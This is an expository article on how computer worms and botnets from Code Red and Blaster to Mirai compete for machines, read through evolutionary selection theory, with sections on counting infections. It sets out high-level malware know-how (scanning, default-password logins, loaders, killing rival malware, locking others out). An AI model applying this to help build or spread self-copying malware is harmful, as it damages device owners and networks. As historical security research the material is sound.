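# Competition among worms and botnets as a record of selection in self-copying software

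## Worms, botnets and what counts as selection

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help. A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by one operator, who may use them to flood websites with traffic, mine cryptocurrency or resell their internet connections. Since the early 2000s, worms and botnets have competed for the same computers, routers and cameras, and some delete any rivals they find there. Biologists would recognize the pattern, in which copies multiply, versions differ, and some versions displace others. It is harder to say whether natural selection explains it, because people write and run the programs. The answer is also relevant to AI agents that can copy themselves, since malware provides the longest record of self-copying software outside the laboratory.

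Worms and botnets overlap but are not the same. Szor (2005), in *Strategies of Computer Worms*, treats worms as a subclass of computer viruses that replicate mainly over networks. A worm may have no operator, and a botnet does not need a worm. In November 2026 Google disrupted x.cpe, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices. According to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026), Google linked the backdoor in the devices' built-in software to their manufacturer, Videostrong. A botnet like that can grow as more devices are sold, without any infection causing another.

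### How an infection spreads

A machine infected with a typical worm first scans for targets by sending short probes to many internet addresses, often picked at random, and noting which ones answer. The worm then enters a new machine through an unchanged factory-set password or an unpatched flaw, and installs and runs a copy of itself. If the worm belongs to a botnet, the new copy also opens a link to the operator, usually through a control server that sends commands to every infected machine, or "bot". Some botnets are peer-to-peer, meaning that the bots pass commands to each other without a central server.

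Marzano, Alexander and colleagues (2018), in *The Evolution of Bashlite and Mirai IoT Botnets*, describe how two families of malware for routers, cameras and similar devices divide the work of spreading. Scanners find vulnerable devices and report them to a database. A loader, which is a server run by the operator, then logs in to those devices and installs the malware. In Mirai the bots do the scanning but the loader delivers the program, so strictly speaking a Mirai bot does not copy itself. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, call the family "worm-like", which seems about right.

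Operators also copy and edit one another's code, so a malware family splits into strains. A strain (or variant) is a distinguishable version of a family, usually run by one operator or group.

### Why operators do not share

An operator makes money from an infected machine by using up its resources. GreedyRat, a botnet of Android TV boxes, sells its victims' home bandwidth. The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reports an estimate of more than 100,000 active machines a day. Two such programs on one box would have to share its connection, just as two cryptocurrency-mining programs would have to share its processor.

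This reasoning is weaker for botnets that attack websites. Marzano and colleagues grouped the commands of Bashlite and Mirai operators into sessions and found that about 80% of sessions lasted less than 15 minutes, with long idle stretches in between. Two operators could often use the same camera without getting in each other's way, so co-infection (two strains running on one machine) need not harm either of them much. But an operator who tolerates a rival that can kill competing malware is likely to lose the device. According to Trend Micro's *Caught in the Crossfire*, the three code bases behind most of the fighting over such devices, Kaiten, Qbot (another name for Bashlite) and Mirai, can all kill both malware that is already on the device and malware that arrives later.

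A strain can increase its share of infected machines by deleting rivals or by spreading faster, for example by scanning more quickly or trying more passwords. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. The basic reproduction number applies when every machine is open to infection, and the effective number applies under current conditions, when owners have patched some machines and rivals already occupy others.

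Eviction means removing a rival strain that is running on a machine. Lockout means closing the entry point after infection so that no other strain can follow. Bashlite and Mirai both do this by disabling the device's remote-login services. How long the benefit lasts depends on persistence, a strain's ability to survive a reboot. Antonakakis and colleagues note that Mirai infections do not survive one. After a reboot, the entry point is open again, and whichever strain finds the device first can infect it. Fast scanning may therefore help a strain without persistence more than a thorough lockout does.

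A strain can also avoid direct competition by infecting a niche, a group of machines that its rivals cannot infect or do not target. The niche lasts until somebody copies the exploit used to infect those machines. *Before Toasters Rise Up* describes operators adding many exploits for specific devices to their botnets, apparently to raise their infection rate and beat the competition.

### The three conditions

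The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from *The Units of Selection* by the biologist Lewontin (1970). Individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, genetic or otherwise, and argued that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, so his conditions don't rule out programs.

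His 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable, but the argument requires this only of the trait. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) gives the example of a population in which tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families. Height will increase in the next generation even if being tall no longer brings an advantage.

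For malware, the natural "individual" is one infection on one machine. Variation means that infections differ in traits that affect how they spread, such as scanning speed, the list of passwords they try, or whether they delete rival programs.

Inheritance means that a new infection resembles the one that caused it more than it resembles an infection picked at random from the population. Godfrey-Smith stresses that this is enough and that copying need not be exact. A worm that carries its own code to the next machine meets this condition easily. The case is less clear with a loader, because the new machine receives whatever file the operator's server holds that day. If the operator swaps the file, a bot running last month's version will produce "offspring" that run this month's version.

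Differences in reproduction mean that some infections cause more new infections than others, or cause them sooner. Godfrey-Smith illustrates the effect of timing with two imagined types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves two offspring, but A doubles daily while B grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41. The ratio of A to B therefore also rises by a factor of 1.41 a day and increases tenfold in less than a week. In the same way, one strain can outgrow another even if their reproduction numbers are equal. The pace depends on the growth-rate difference, which is one strain's growth rate per day minus its rival's. In this example it is ln 2 − ln √2, or roughly 0.35 per day.

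On Godfrey-Smith's account, the fact that programmers design malware variants on purpose does not rule out evolution by natural selection. He does not require variation to be random, and he sees no theoretical importance within biology in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He does concede that selection may explain less when variation is directed, and the real dispute about malware seems to be over how much selection explains. If an operator adds a new way to infect machines and the strain triples its number of infected machines, the new version has out-reproduced the others, but most of what needs explaining is how the operator came to write it.

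Losses alone can change the mix of strains, even when nothing copies itself. A takedown is action by police, companies or network operators that cuts a botnet off from its operator. If it also leads to the removal of one strain's infections, the surviving strain makes up a larger fraction of those left. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, in which disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. He concludes that such culling is part of evolution by natural selection but is not enough unless the survivors go on to multiply.

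### Taking machines and finding empty ones

Selection can occur without conflict. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either can use. If one divides faster, it becomes steadily more common, even though neither takes anything from the other. Worms in a large population of unprotected devices are in much the same position.

A strain's share, meaning the fraction of all infected machines in a contested pool that it holds at a given time, can rise without a rival losing any machines. If strains A and B each start with 10,000 machines and A grows to 40,000 by infecting free devices while B stays at 10,000, A's share rises from 50% to 80%. A's share rises by the same amount if the total stays at 20,000 and A ends up with 16,000 machines and B with 4,000, but in this case B has lost 6,000. The share therefore has to be read alongside B's absolute numbers. If B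 could never have infected the 30,000 devices A gained in the first case, those devices belong to a niche and should not count towards the contested pool.

Even a fall in strain B's numbers doesn't show that strain A evicted it. A takeover is a machine passing from one strain to another, whether the new strain evicted the old one or the old one had already gone. If an observer sees B's traffic from a camera on Monday and A's on Tuesday, a takeover has occurred. Calling it an eviction would require evidence that B was still running when A arrived, because an overnight reboot could have removed B first and would look the same from outside.

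### How researchers watch

Honeypots are decoy machines that pose as vulnerable ones. Marzano and colleagues ran 47 of them in Brazil for most of 2017 and logged 342 million commands from about 2.4 million addresses. The decoys returned the answers a real device would give, without executing the commands, so that the attacker's script would continue and reveal where its program came from. The team also ran fake bots, which connected to control servers and recorded the orders. Honeypots are good at identifying strains because they catch the program itself, but a decoy that imitates only one service, such as remote login, will miss strains that enter some other way.

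A network telescope is a block of unused IP addresses that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, so most of what arrives is scanning or stray traffic. Antonakakis and colleagues used a telescope of 4.7 million addresses and identified Mirai by a quirk in how it built its probes. Chance alone would have produced about 86 packets with that quirk in the whole dataset, and they recorded 116.2 billion. A telescope shows total growth very well, but the quirk alone cannot separate strains that inherit the same scanning code, because their probes all carry it.

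The researchers used lookups of control servers to tell the strains apart. Mirai bots find their server by name, and each lookup leaves a trace in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. From 1,028 samples of the malware, the researchers extracted 67 control-server names and sorted them into 33 groups with shared infrastructure. They then estimated each strain's relative size from the lookups. A large US internet provider supplied the record of its customers' lookups, but Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of infections, so a strain that was strong in those countries could look small.

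Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server, but researchers can crawl them by repeatedly querying the network for the members present. One group made a full crawl of Hajime, a peer-to-peer botnet of household devices, every 16 minutes. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) reports that 28 days of those crawls yielded 2,254,532 IP addresses.

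### Addresses are not machines

That last figure counts addresses, not infected devices, and the two numbers are probably not close. Internet providers reassign addresses, some of them every day, and a machine with a new address looks like a new machine. If an address lasts *d* days on average and researchers watch for *T* days, one machine will show up under about 1 + *T*/*d* addresses, the one it began with plus one for each change. With daily reassignment, one camera would show up under about 29 addresses in four weeks.

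Böck and colleagues measured how much counting IP addresses overstates the number of machines, using a network of measuring devices whose true number they knew. The address count was 1.14 times the true number over a day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days. They then corrected botnet counts using the typical address lifetime in each provider's network. In a February 2018 sample of Mirai infections, 37,389 addresses corresponded to an estimated 8,654 machines. The sample covered only the few networks with good data on address lifetimes, and the correction undercounts machines when infections are brief. For example, seven machines infected for one day each in a given week may count as roughly one.

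The other common remedy is to count over a short period. Antonakakis and colleagues counted only the machines that were scanning at the start of each hour and found a peak of about 600,000 infections, although 55.4 million addresses had sent Mirai probes over the seven months. A short count misses infected machines that are switched off at the time. It is also closer to a measure of a botnet's live population than of its footprint. Monrose (2007), in *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?*, defines the footprint as all the machines a botnet has infected over its lifetime and the live population as the bots connected at one moment. For the botnets in *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All*, footprints could exceed 100,000 while live populations were normally a few thousand.

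Much of the confusion in news reports comes from mixing these measures. When authorities disrupted the Sality botnet in September 2026, *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years* (Ahmed, 2026) reported 11 million IP addresses, while TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints* gave a figure about 700 times smaller. The likeliest explanation is that the larger figure accumulates addresses over a long period and the smaller one counts machines at around the time of the takedown. XLab was more careful in *Kimwolf Exposed*. The company registered one of the Kimwolf botnet's control addresses and saw 2.7 million IP addresses connect over three days in December 2025, with 1.83 million on the busiest day, but it warned that such counts cannot establish the true number of devices.

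Counting addresses can also undercount infections, because several infected devices behind one home router share a single public address. In the Hajime data, 9.5% of addresses showed signs of two or more bots at once. Identifiers that the malware assigns would help, but Hajime's identifiers change when a device reboots.

The error varies between strains, so it doesn't cancel out when researchers compare the strains' shares. Böck and colleagues point out that botnets concentrate in different networks, so one botnet can appear much larger than another only because its victims' providers reassign addresses more often. Comparisons are safest when researchers count both strains in the same networks and over the same hour.

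## Windows worms that deleted their rivals, 2001 to 2004

In the summer of 2001, two worms competed for servers running IIS, Microsoft's web server software, by exploiting the same flaw. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California recorded counts of attacks from both on its network.

### Code Red and Code Red II

The first version of Code Red to spread widely, known as Code Red I, appeared on July 19, 2001. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled its growth with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists use for infections in a closed population:

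da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here *a* is the fraction of vulnerable servers already infected, and *K* is the number of servers that one infected server can find and infect per hour at the start, when nearly all vulnerable servers are uninfected. Growth slows as *a* approaches 1 because more of the worm's probes hit servers it has already infected.

On July 19 the best fit for *K* was about 1.8. The worm stopped at midnight because its author had limited spreading to the first part of each month, but machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it until August 1. It then spread rapidly again, with a *K* of about 0.7. The code was the same, so fewer vulnerable servers must have remained, a little under 40% of the July number. Owners had apparently fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in under two weeks.

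Code Red II arrived on August 4. Despite its name, it shared no code with Code Red I. It tried nearby addresses first, installed a back door (a hidden way into the machine for later use) and had a built-in end date of October 1. According to Staniford and his co-authors, competition with Code Red II suppressed Code Red I for a while. In *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, Paxson (2005) says that Code Red II killed off Code Red I, which came back once its "predator" was gone.

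Code Red II's end date worked like an ecology experiment in which a researcher removes one species to see whether another recovers. Code Red I did recover, which is fair but not conclusive evidence that Code Red II had been suppressing it. Staniford and colleagues write that working out the interplay between the two worms would be a significant undertaking, and they could not explain why Code Red I grew stronger with each monthly return. Code Red I had also lost more than half of its targets to patching before Code Red II existed, so a simple comparison of July with late August would wrongly attribute the effect of patching to Code Red II.

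It is also unclear how often the two worms were on one machine at the same time. Over several months the laboratory confirmed attacks from 139,000 hosts with Code Red I, 125,000 with Code Red II and 63,000 with Nimda, a worm released that September. About 20,000 hosts were infected with two of the three. Some may have had both at once, but a host could equally have had one in August and another in October.

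One way Nimda spread was by scanning for back doors that Code Red II had left behind. A Code Red II infection therefore made a machine easier for the next worm to enter, instead of locking that worm out. The pattern recurred in 2004. eWeek's *Symantec Report Bares Internet Threats* describes a worm called Doomjuice that entered through back doors left by Mydoom. In *A Brief History of Scanning*, Allman, Paxson and Terrell (2007) found attackers searching for the back door of another worm, Sasser.

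### Blaster and Welchia

Two years after Code Red, a new worm removed Blaster, a worm that had started spreading a week earlier, and then patched the vulnerability Blaster exploited. Symantec called the new worm Welchia, and others called it Nachi.

Blaster and Welchia both used a flaw in the Windows remote procedure call service, which lets a program on one computer run functions on another. Microsoft published a patch on July 16, 2003. Donelan's chronology in *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks* shows that owners had plenty of warning, with advisories from the US Department of Homeland Security on July 24 and 30 and extensive press coverage. Blaster appeared on August 11. Its author had set infected machines to flood Microsoft's update site on August 16, but Microsoft avoided the attack by removing the site's address from the domain name system. Welchia appeared on August 18.

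Naraine (2003), in *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*, reports that once Welchia was on a machine, it looked for Blaster's program file and deleted it. It then tried to download the Microsoft patch that would keep Blaster from returning. If the patch installed successfully, Welchia rebooted the computer so that it would take effect. The worm would not try to remove itself until 2004. Ken Dunham of the security company iDefense suggested that this delay might give it time to patch most vulnerable computers.

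Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warns that the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave the machine vulnerable and interfere with a later, proper installation.

Blaster had a partial defense of its own, probably by accident. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, note that on Windows 2000 a Blaster infection left the attacked service unable to accept another infection. Welchia would have had to wait for a reboot or use its other route, a flaw in IIS 5.0 that Blaster did not use. That flaw also gave Welchia a niche, since it could enter some web servers that Blaster could not.

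The worst disruption came from the way Welchia looked for targets. Before attacking an address, it sent a "ping", a small message that checks whether a machine is there, and it sent these very fast. On August 27, Pearson (2003) reported in *ICMP on Abilene* that pings entering Abilene, a US research network, regularly peaked at about 450,000 packets a second. Local routers also had to look up each address that the worm probed, including unused ones, and some became unstable. Symantec told ITWeb that the traffic was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Weaver and Ellis blame Welchia, not Blaster, for disrupting the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

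### Why Blaster declined

Counts of Blaster infections vary widely. A network telescope covering 1/256 of all internet addresses recorded the worm from at most about 106,000 addresses in a day. Symantec had counted over 572,000 infections by August 18. Microsoft later said that its removal tool had helped clean 8 million computers in January 2004 alone. Firewalls and filters probably explain part of the gap, because they can keep an infected machine's probes inside the local network, where a telescope cannot detect them.

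Welchia is even harder to count. Donelan explains that it concentrated on networks near the infected machine, a fixed list of networks in China and certain other address ranges, so telescopes elsewhere would have missed many infections. Traffic on one network gives a rough idea of its size. Lewinski (2004), the network's operator, reported that Welchia had made up about half of all incoming flows. Paxson says that most of the infections attributed to Blaster were really Welchia. That is plausible, because both worms probed the same port and a simple count of probes after August 18 would have included both. Symantec (2004) put the combined victims of Blaster, Welchia and the email worm Sobig.F in the millions, but did not determine how many belonged to each.

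Welchia cannot have caused Blaster's main decline, which began before Welchia appeared. On the telescope, Blaster peaked at nearly 15,000 addresses an hour and began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak. The number then halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days before levelling off. Symantec estimated that Blaster was already spreading at only 15% of its peak rate when Welchia appeared.

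Patching by owners can explain only part of Blaster's apparent decline. Its half-life was 12 hours, whereas owners had taken most of two weeks to fix half the servers open to Code Red. Donelan found that patching follows a steady decay and that phone calls, emails and press coverage do little to speed it up. Network operators could act much faster by blocking the port that Blaster used or disconnecting infected machines. Some of the apparent decline was therefore probably due to filters hiding machines that were still running Blaster.

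Welchia may well have removed many of the infections that remained after August 18, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Its end date allows a test like the one with Code Red II. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of Welchia's hosts before January 1, 2004, and thought the rest lost the worm when they rebooted in the new year. If Welchia had been suppressing Blaster, Blaster should then have rebounded, but the telescope's Blaster count hardly changed that month. Perhaps Welchia had not been suppressing Blaster much, or perhaps the patches it installed continued to protect those hosts. Microsoft also released its removal tool on January 6, so the test can't isolate Welchia's effect.

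Blaster outlasted the worm written to delete it. Naraine (2005), in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, reports that Microsoft was still removing 500 to 800 copies a day in 2005. Jason Garms of Microsoft attributed these to reinfection after people reinstalled Windows from the original discs or rolled it back to an earlier state, which left their machines vulnerable again.

Welchia had been spreading very well, and most of its copies disappeared because its author had written in an end date, which every copy inherited. It would therefore be odd to call its disappearance a defeat by competitors or evidence that it was badly adapted to its surroundings. A version without the date would have had an enormous advantage in January 2004, but somebody would have had to write it. People did write new versions of Code Red II. Paxson's slides show that it returned with an end date of October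 2003 and that another release followed in January 2004.

He also credits the arrival of Blaster with cleaning up 80% of the Code Red II infections then active. The two worms used different flaws, so the most likely explanation is that Blaster reduced Code Red II indirectly, by alarming owners into updating their machines, which closed the older hole as well.

### Releasing worms to patch machines

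Some people saw Welchia as a crude version of a good idea. If a malicious worm can reach hundreds of thousands of vulnerable machines before their owners patch them, a benign worm might get there first, or follow and clean up. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a way to turn a captured worm into an "anti-worm" that disinfects machines carrying the original. They tested it in simulations based on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, a very fast worm of January 2003, and argued that an anti-worm could be effective but had important limitations. In his slides, Paxson described automatic anti-worms as exactly as crazy as they sound, though he considered creating patches automatically less crazy than it sounds.

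Weaver and Ellis make the most detailed case against using benign worms to stop malicious ones. Their first argument is about speed. They simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine sending 200 probes a second. A benign worm of equal speed then started from one machine. Even when it started after the malicious worm had infected only 0.01% of the vulnerable machines, it protected less than 3% of them in the median run. When it started after 0.1% or more were infected, its effect was negligible.

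At 0.01% the malicious worm has 30 machines and the benign worm has one. If both multiply at the same rate, the ratio stays at about 30 to 1 until no free machines are left. The benign worm ends up with roughly one machine in 31, or 3.2%, which is close to the simulated result. If both worms had started together, each would have ended up with half on average. A faster benign worm would do better, but Weaver and Ellis argue that writers of malicious worms can use the same techniques to make theirs faster.

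That simulation models a race for uninfected machines, but Welchia also took over machines that were already infected. A late worm that removes its rival can catch up, which the simulation doesn't allow. Weaver and Ellis accept this possibility but think it depends on carelessness by the first worm's author. By 2006 attackers routinely closed the hole they had used to get in, so a benign worm would need a different flaw, or a flaw in the malicious worm itself. Blaster was an easier target than most because its author had made no deliberate attempt to keep others out.

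Their other objections are about control, and Welchia is evidence for them. Its faulty scanner did more damage to networks than the worm Welchia was removing. A more careful author could have slowed the scanner down, so this does not show that every benign worm must clog the network. But someone responding to a live outbreak has only hours to write and test a program for machines of unknown configuration, and cannot recall it if it goes wrong. Installing a patch may require a reboot, which on a critical system could do more harm than the original infection. Releasing the worm would also be a crime in most countries, whatever its purpose, because it breaks into other people's computers.

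Weaver and Ellis recommend patch-management software, which an owner installs in advance to receive updates. Because it is already on the machines it updates, it does not have to scan for them, and it can deliver patches faster than a worm can spread. This argument is convincing for company networks, but patch management does little for home users who have never installed a patch, and Blaster persisted on their machines. The case against good worms is therefore stronger than the case that patch management can replace them.

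It is not known whether Welchia's author meant it as a good worm. Weaver and Ellis regard it as an ordinary competitor. It opened a back door, and they think it patched machines to prevent double infection and deleted Blaster because Blaster made infected systems unstable. The author's intentions hardly matter to the contest between the two worms, because a worm written to keep a machine for itself and a worm written to protect the machine would both delete the rival and close the hole. The intent behind later worms said to protect devices, such as Hajime, is similarly unclear.

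A second version of Welchia came out in early 2004. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, it spread through two more Windows flaws, patched some versions of Windows and removed files left by Mydoom. Other worms were also targeting Mydoom by then.

### Netsky, Bagle and Mydoom

Netsky, Bagle and Mydoom spread mainly as email attachments. The recipient usually had to open the file, so they were not worms in the strict sense, although nearly everyone called them that.

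Blaster and Welchia needed the same unpatched service, so whichever worm closed it could shut the other out. Email worms relied instead on people opening attachments. An email worm could still delete a rival, but keeping it out was much harder, because the next message carrying it could still arrive. A worm could try to block a rival's program from running, but its author would have to keep up with every new version. Sharing a computer also did fairly little harm to either worm, since both could send email from it.

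Antivirus software also mattered more. Mail servers and home computers checked attachments against the signatures of known malware, so a worm could lose much of its reach within hours of its discovery. A slightly altered copy could get through until antivirus companies added a signature for it.

The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004) counted nine new versions of Bagle and three of Netsky between February 27 and March 3. In iTnews' *Bagle, Netsky and MyDoom feud at your expense*, Mikko Hypponen of the antivirus company F-Secure said that Bagle's author seemed to be watching how quickly companies detected each version, then changing the code and immediately releasing another. If he was right, much of the rapid change was a response to antivirus software and would have happened without any rival worm.

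The new Netsky worms removed both Bagle and Mydoom from infected computers. Mail & Guardian's *A nest of worms on the internet* (2004) names Bagle.C as one target. Mydoom's creators, apparently in response, released Mydoom.G, which Netsky did not disable. Bagle may have attacked its rivals too. Kramarenko (2004), in *Internet*, cites the antivirus company Sophos as finding that earlier versions of Bagle and Netsky each removed traces of their rivals.

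The worm writers also left messages for one another in their code. Bagle.J contained a complaint that Netsky was ruining "our business" and an offer to start a war, according to Silicon Republic's *It's war as worm writers trade secret insults in code* (2004). Netsky.F, which Network Computing dates to the following day, contained a message calling Bagle a "looser". Mydoom.G contained an insult aimed at Netsky's author.

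The word "business" may have been meant literally. Chris Belthoff of Sophos told the NZ Herald that spammers were believed to be behind Mydoom and Bagle, because many versions left back doors that let others send spam from the infected computer. He saw no profit motive behind Netsky. If he was right, Netsky's author was destroying other people's income without earning any himself, so the two sides were not competing for the same resource. Steven Sundermeier, an executive at the security company Central Command, wondered in The Register whether the feud was a smokescreen, but the only reason he gave was that virus writers can't be trusted.

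The relative success of each worm is difficult to judge. Antivirus companies could see how many infected emails each worm sent, but not reliably infer how many computers it had infected. One computer can send thousands of copies, and a version that sends mail faster will look more common even if it is on fewer computers. A reliable estimate would require counts of infected machines, preferably with a record of which worms were on each one. Without that data, no one can tell how many Bagle and Mydoom infections Netsky removed, or how many of those computers were infected with a newer version the next day.

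In IT Pro's *Criminal gangs engage in turf war over botnets*, a researcher named Gostev credits the arrest of Netsky's author, an 18-year-old German called Sven Jaschan, with ending the contest, but adds that Jaschan's worms remained among the most widespread in email traffic. The arrest stopped Jaschan from releasing new versions of Netsky, but existing copies kept mailing themselves out without instructions from him.

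## The first rivals of Mirai, 2016 to 2017

Mirai was a botnet of security cameras, video recorders and home routers that appeared in the summer of 2016. On September 30 one of its authors posted the source code on the online forum Hackforums, and other operators began running their own versions against the same devices. New versions of Mirai multiplied after its authors gave it up, unlike those of Netsky, which had stopped when police arrested its author. Antonakakis and colleagues followed the Mirai family from August 2016 to February 2017. In the first two months its main rival was an older family, and after that its rivals were mostly other copies of Mirai.

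### BASHLITE

The older family was BASHLITE, also called Qbot or Gafgyt. Its source code leaked in early 2015. By August 2016 operators had turned it into more than a dozen variants, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Attack of Things!* (2016). At the peak, more than a million bots were taking part in attacks, most of them cameras and video recorders. A few operators controlled most of the bots. In July the median control server was in contact with 74 bots, while the largest had nearly 120,000.

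Antonakakis and colleagues describe Mirai as an evolution of BASHLITE, which guessed logins from six usernames and 14 passwords. The released version of Mirai had 62 username-password pairs, including most of BASHLITE's and others specific to routers and cameras. Mirai also scanned much more efficiently because it sent probes without keeping track of each one.

At least one programmer worked on both BASHLITE and Mirai. Josiah White, who later pleaded guilty to helping create Mirai, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, that he had written the code that spreads BASHLITE to new machines. A former associate thought White had written Mirai's spreading code too. Mirai therefore resembles BASHLITE because people reused a design that worked. No BASHLITE infection ever produced a Mirai infection, so Mirai descends from BASHLITE in the way one car model descends from another.

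### How Mirai took and held a device

A Mirai bot probed random internet addresses for Telnet, an old remote-login service, skipping a fixed list of networks. When a device answered, the bot tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from its list of 62. If one worked, the bot sent the device's address and login to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then installed a version of Mirai that matched the device.

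If the bots picked uniformly among the 62 username and password pairs, a device that accepted only one of them would be compromised on about one visit in six. If enough bots were scanning, it could still be compromised within the hour, even after several failed visits.

Once running, the program deleted its own file and gave its process a random name. This made it harder to find but also meant that a reboot removed it. It shut down the device's remote-login services and killed competing malware, including the Qbot and .anime families and other versions of Mirai. Then it scanned for other devices to infect while waiting for commands. Experts told KrebsOnSecurity (2016) that other bots could reinfect a vulnerable device within minutes of a reboot.

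It is not clear when Mirai began deleting rivals. On July 10, 2016, its author, posting as "Anna-Senpai", warned Hackforums members that his malware would remove Qbot from devices and keep it out. KrebsOnSecurity reports that other members first dismissed this as a taunt, but that their later posts showed it was working. The earliest sample in which Antonakakis and colleagues found Mirai aggressively killing rivals dates from September 29. They had only 24 samples from before the release of the source code, all uploaded to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal, so they could easily have missed an earlier version that did the same. The July program may also have been a forerunner of Mirai, since Mirai's distinctive probes first reached their network telescope on August 1.

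### Did Mirai displace BASHLITE?

Allison Nixon and Pierre Lamy, two researchers at the security company Flashpoint, recalled a massive shift in infection patterns around July and wrote that the new species, Mirai, "choked out all the others". That is hard to reconcile with figures from Level 3, the telecommunications company that published *Attack of Things!*, which still attributed nearly a million devices to BASHLITE at the beginning of October. The total may have included many devices that BASHLITE no longer controlled, but it does not suggest that the family was close to extinction.

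Level 3 also compared the two botnets and found, according to Threatpost, that 24% of Mirai's hosts overlapped with BASHLITE's bots. The two families targeted the same devices. But if the figure is roughly right, about three quarters of Mirai's hosts had no recorded BASHLITE infection, and Mirai probably gained most of them without evicting a rival. The true overlap could be higher, because Level 3 had an incomplete view of both botnets. It could also be lower if some matches were different devices that had used the same address at different times.

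The operators also targeted each other's control servers. Anna-Senpai sent abuse complaints to the companies hosting Qbot control servers, and when one of them, Frantech, ignored him, he attacked it with Mirai until it shut the server down. Around September 18, BASHLITE's operators flooded Mirai's control servers with traffic, though Level 3 could not tell whether they wanted to shut Mirai down or take over its bots.

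Later that month Mirai lost a control server in the same way Qbot had been losing them. Robert Coelho, whose company protected game servers that Mirai was attacking, complained to one internet provider after another until the fifth, Telia Sonera, cut the server off. Anna-Senpai congratulated him. Coelho estimated that the shutdown reduced the attacks to 80 gigabits per second, compared with a peak of more than 600 in the attack on Krebs's site that month.

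An operator can lose most of a botnet's use this way without losing any infections. The bots no longer receive orders, but they presumably keep rivals out until their devices reboot. A strain's success therefore depends partly on its operator's choice of hosting company, which is not a trait of the program.

### The first two months of growth

On August 1, 2016, somebody scanned the internet for about two hours from a single address at a US hosting company. Mirai appeared about 40 minutes after the scan ended. In the first minute, 834 devices began scanning. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours.

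Antonakakis and colleagues give an initial doubling time of about 75 minutes, slower than Code Red's 37 minutes or Blaster's nine. That pace can't have lasted long, because 16 doublings in 20 hours would have turned 834 devices into about 55 million. Growth in the first ten minutes, however, was far too fast for a 75-minute doubling time. The loader was probably working through a list of vulnerable devices found by the preliminary scan. If so, most of the first 11,000 infections came from the operator's server, not from other infected devices, and are of little use for estimating Mirai's reproduction number.

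The researchers suggest three reasons for the comparatively slow growth: the devices were weak and had little bandwidth, the bots tried few logins on each visit, and the loader couldn't keep up. They do not choose between these reasons. If the loader was the bottleneck, adding bots would have found more victims but not infected them any faster.

By September the hourly count of infected devices had levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. Mirai's author gave similar figures in the post releasing the code. He wrote that he usually had up to 380,000 bots, but that the number had fallen to about 300,000 as internet providers cleaned up after the attack on Krebs's site. MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016) counted only 72,000 addresses in 12 hours, but it cautioned that its sensors could not have detected every bot in that time because a bot takes a long time to scan the whole internet.

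### The source release

Joven (2018), in *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath*, lists four leaks of similar malware before Mirai's, starting with Hydra in 2008. His figures suggest that Mirai made up about 3% of malware samples for such devices in 2016 and 49% in 2017. These percentages are based on counts of files, so they measure how many versions people built, not how many devices those versions infected. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) draws on more than 32,000 Mirai samples for its classification.

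Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 different password lists in their 1,028 samples, with 371 unique passwords in all. They could trace every later list back to the one in the released code. The lists form a real family tree with a common ancestor, though its branches arose because operators edited the files in different directions.

The 33 clusters of control servers had no infrastructure in common, but the researchers could not link each cluster to a different operator. Several clusters attacked the same victims, which suggests that some had the same operator. Others were hostile to each other. Of the 484 control-server addresses that issued attack commands, 47 were also targets of Mirai attacks.

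Level 3's estimate of the number of Mirai bots rose from 213,000 to 493,000 after the release of its source code, but the hourly telescope count shows no comparable jump in October. Level 3 counted addresses that contacted control servers it knew about, so its total would rise as it discovered more servers, even if the number of bots stayed the same. The telescope count suggests that the release mostly divided a population of about the same size among more strains.

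### Which strain was ahead

The best evidence of each cluster's size is the record of control-server lookups from a large US internet provider. The table shows the five clusters with the highest daily peaks.

| Cluster | Most lookups in a day | Known attacks | Changes noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61,440 | Dyn, a US company that runs domain name servers; gaming sites | None |
| 1 | 58,335 | KrebsOnSecurity; OVH, a French hosting company | The original botnet |
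| 2 | 36,378 | Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company | Scanned for a router flaw; generated new server names automatically; stopped skipping US military networks |
| 13 | 9,657 | None listed | None listed |
| 7 | 9,467 | None listed | Scanned for the same router flaw |

Cluster 1 dominated in late September and early October, then gave way to clusters 2 and 6 by the middle of the month.

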